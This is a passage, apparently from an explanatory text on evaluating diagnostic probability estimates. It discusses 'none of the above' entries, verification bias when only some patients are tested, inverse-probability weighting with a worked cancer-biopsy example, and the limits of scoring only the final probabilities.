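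Adding an entry for "none of the above", as in that study's second run, solves both problems. But an assessor can then score 1 without naming the disease, by putting all the probability on that entry, and merging many diseases into one entry changes the scores. A clinician who wants to know whether the program could have named the disease has to check that separately.

### Patients whom nobody tested further

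Hospitals often learn the final diagnosis only for patients who had a biopsy, a scan or an operation. Those patients tend to be the ones whose diagnosis was in doubt, so their average score can differ a lot from the average for all patients.

Suppose a program estimates a 10% chance of cancer for each of 800 patients and a 60% chance for each of 200 others, and both estimates are accurate. Its average Q is 0.82 in the first group, 0.52 in the second, and 0.76 overall. If doctors biopsy all 200 high-risk patients but only 80 of the low-risk ones, the average among patients with a known diagnosis falls to 0.61, even though the program is no worse, because most of the low-risk patients are missing from the average.

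The usual remedy is to weight each tested patient by one divided by the chance of being tested. The 80 low-risk patients had a one-in-ten chance, so each one tested counts ten times, which brings the average back to 0.76. This makes the result depend heavily on a few patients. It also assumes that, within each group, doctors didn't choose patients who looked sicker. If they did, researchers have to record what the doctors noticed and account for it. If doctors tested nobody in a group, weighting can't recover that group's missing scores.

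The problem is worse when doctors use the program's output to decide who gets tested. If the program gives a patient who has cancer a near-zero probability of having it, the patient may never get the biopsy that would have revealed the mistake. To find such cases, a hospital can test a random sample of the patients it would normally send home, or follow all of them for long enough to see who becomes ill. Random testing exposes some healthy people to an invasive procedure, and follow-up can take years.

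### How the assessor reached the probabilities

Even when the list of diagnoses is complete and the correct one is certain, Q measures only the final probabilities. A doctor who reaches 0.95 for appendicitis after an examination and a blood test gets the same score as one who orders three scans first, or who copies the number from a colleague. A program can also score well by relying on a clue that won't be present elsewhere, such as a note in the record showing that a surgeon has already been called.

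A hospital can grade the choice of tests by subtracting from Q for each one, but it must then decide how many points to deduct for a scan. It can also let the assessor choose the tests instead of supplying every result. Ling's experiment did this with GPT-5.5 and exposed a weakness that scores on fully written-out cases would not reveal. Someone with medical training has to read the reasoning to judge it, which takes longer than computing a score and brings back the disagreements between graders that a formula avoids.
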